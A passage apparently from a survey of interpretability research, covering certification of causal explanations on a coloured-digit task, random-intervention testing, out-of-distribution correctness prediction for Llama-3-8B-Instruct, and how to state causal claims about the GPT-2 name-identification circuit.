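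If the right explanation was among the candidates, it has not been ruled out. All the remaining candidates agree with it, so they also predict the network's behavior correctly under allowed interventions that nobody has run.

To test the method, Khanzadeh and colleagues used images of three handwritten digits, each with a colour between green and red. One digit, the pointer, selects the left digit if the pointer is below 5 and the right digit otherwise. The network should output 1 if the selected digit is at least 5. In the images available to the researcher, large digits are reddish and small ones greenish, so a network could solve the task using colour alone. Ordinary image networks trained on 60,000 such images made no mistakes on new ones. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' outputs differed from the answer based on shape 26% of the time.

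The main experiment used 18 networks built so that a single unit encodes how the network represents each digit. Using changes to the images, the method needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image. The right explanation was among the candidates for 96% of the images, and all 1,728 runs on those images ended with a correct certificate, meaning the remaining candidates predicted the network's behavior to within 0.05 on every allowed intervention.

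Three of the networks choose between left and right without using the unit that reports the pointer digit, so changing that unit has no effect. Every candidate explanation assumed that the choice depends on it, and so all of them made the same wrong prediction. The method looks only for disagreements between candidates, so nothing led it to test the unit. When Khanzadeh and colleagues allowed interventions on the unit and set the highest resource limit, 97% of the runs ended with a false certificate. The search was feasible and the surviving candidates agreed, but the restriction to these candidates was false.

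Random interventions can expose such mistakes because they don't depend on what the candidates disagree about. Twenty random interventions refuted 69% of the false certificates. If an explanation is wrong about a share ρ of the interventions, about 3/ρ random tests have a 95% chance of catching it. An explanation that is wrong 5% of the time therefore takes about 60 tests to catch. Measuring its accuracy to within 0.05 would take 600, but a single contradiction is enough to refute an explanation that is claimed to be exact. These 60 tests can miss rarer errors and errors on interventions outside the allowed set.

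### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

An explanation should also predict how the network behaves on unfamiliar inputs. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) used causal variables to predict when Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly.

On the John-and-Mary task, the variable is whether the right answer is the first or the second name. Huang and colleagues first used distributed alignment search to find the directions that carry it. Given a new prompt, they copied its value of the variable into several old prompts that the model had answered correctly. If the model answers the new prompt with the first name and reached that answer in the usual way, it should also answer the patched prompts with their first names. The more often it does, the higher the method's estimate that the new answer is correct.

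The researchers tried this on five tasks, with ten changes to the inputs that made the model less accurate. Each score below is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Task and change | Model's own confidence | Causal variable |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary, with names from another language | 0.77 | 1.00 |
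| Whether a price lies in a given range, with a different currency format | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Multiple-choice questions, with distracting text | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The method ranked first on eight of the ten changes and improved the average score by almost 14% over earlier methods. The gain was small on the multiple-choice questions, probably because they cover many subjects and researchers understand only a small part of how the model answers them.

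Testing how well a variable predicts correctness also provides information that IIA alone does not. Variables with a higher IIA generally predicted correctness better, but some representations in early layers had a high IIA and predicted it poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these representations whether or not its final answer is right.

This is good evidence for the restriction to linear maps, at least on these tasks, because the maps worked on kinds of input they weren't trained on. Reversible maps on the John-and-Mary task failed for unfamiliar names. But the comparison doesn't test rival variables that might predict just as well, and two representations with similar scores could respond differently to an intervention.

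### What a causal claim should state

In a position paper, Joshi and colleagues propose that researchers state what quantity they want to know, which interventions they allow, and which equivalence class remains after the experiments. For example, two iron filings, one of them magnetised, belong to the same class if a researcher can only look at them and weigh them, but not if the researcher also has a magnet.

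In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. In a typical case, a paper describes the result of a patching experiment as "the circuit". Joshi and colleagues attribute this more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings.

The claim that researchers have found the circuit GPT-2 small uses for the John-and-Mary task is a good example. For Asiaee's experiment, the three statements would be:

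- *Quantity*: the average recovery after restoring a set of attention heads.
- *Interventions*: copying the activations of whole heads from clean prompts into corrupted ones.
- *Equivalence class*: at least five sets of heads, with 3 to 13 members, all with a certified recovery of at least 0.95.

Getting from there to "the circuit" requires further assumptions. In the table, "testable" means that a known experiment could check the assumption, and "untested" means that no experiment described so far can establish it. The evidence comes from different versions of the circuit, some defined by heads and others by edges.

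| Assumption | Status | Evidence or possible test |
|---|---|---|
| The heads can restore most of the behaviour | Tested, holds | Recovery of at least 0.95 |
| The circuit and the full model perform equally well | Tested, fails | Equivalence test |
| The rest of the model has no information about the task | Tested, fails | Independence test |
| Every edge is necessary | Tested, fails | About 20% can go |
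| No other circuit can do the task | Tested, fails | Chen and colleagues' rival circuits |
| Whole heads are the right nodes | Testable | Patch single directions within a head and see whether the rest of it matters |
| The circuit also explains other kinds of sentence | Testable | Keep the circuit fixed and measure its recovery on new kinds |
| Patching doesn't activate unusual pathways | Untested | No general way to recognise harmful cases |
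| Some small circuit is the right explanation | Untested | Random interventions could refute a given circuit, but they can't confirm this |

A narrower claim about GPT-2 still holds. Restoring any of several sets of heads recovers, on average, at least 95% of the behaviour for prompts of this kind.

Neel Nanda and others favour a more pragmatic approach, in which researchers judge a method by its success on tasks that matter in practice. Joshi and colleagues reply that such success may not carry over to other uses if rival explanations have not been ruled out. For example, probes built on sparse autoencoder features have failed when the type of input changed.

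How small the equivalence class has to be depends on what the explanation is used for. To steer a model towards politeness, it may be enough to know a group of directions that together represent the concept, even if they can't be separated. Changing one stored fact without disturbing others requires identifying the individual variables.
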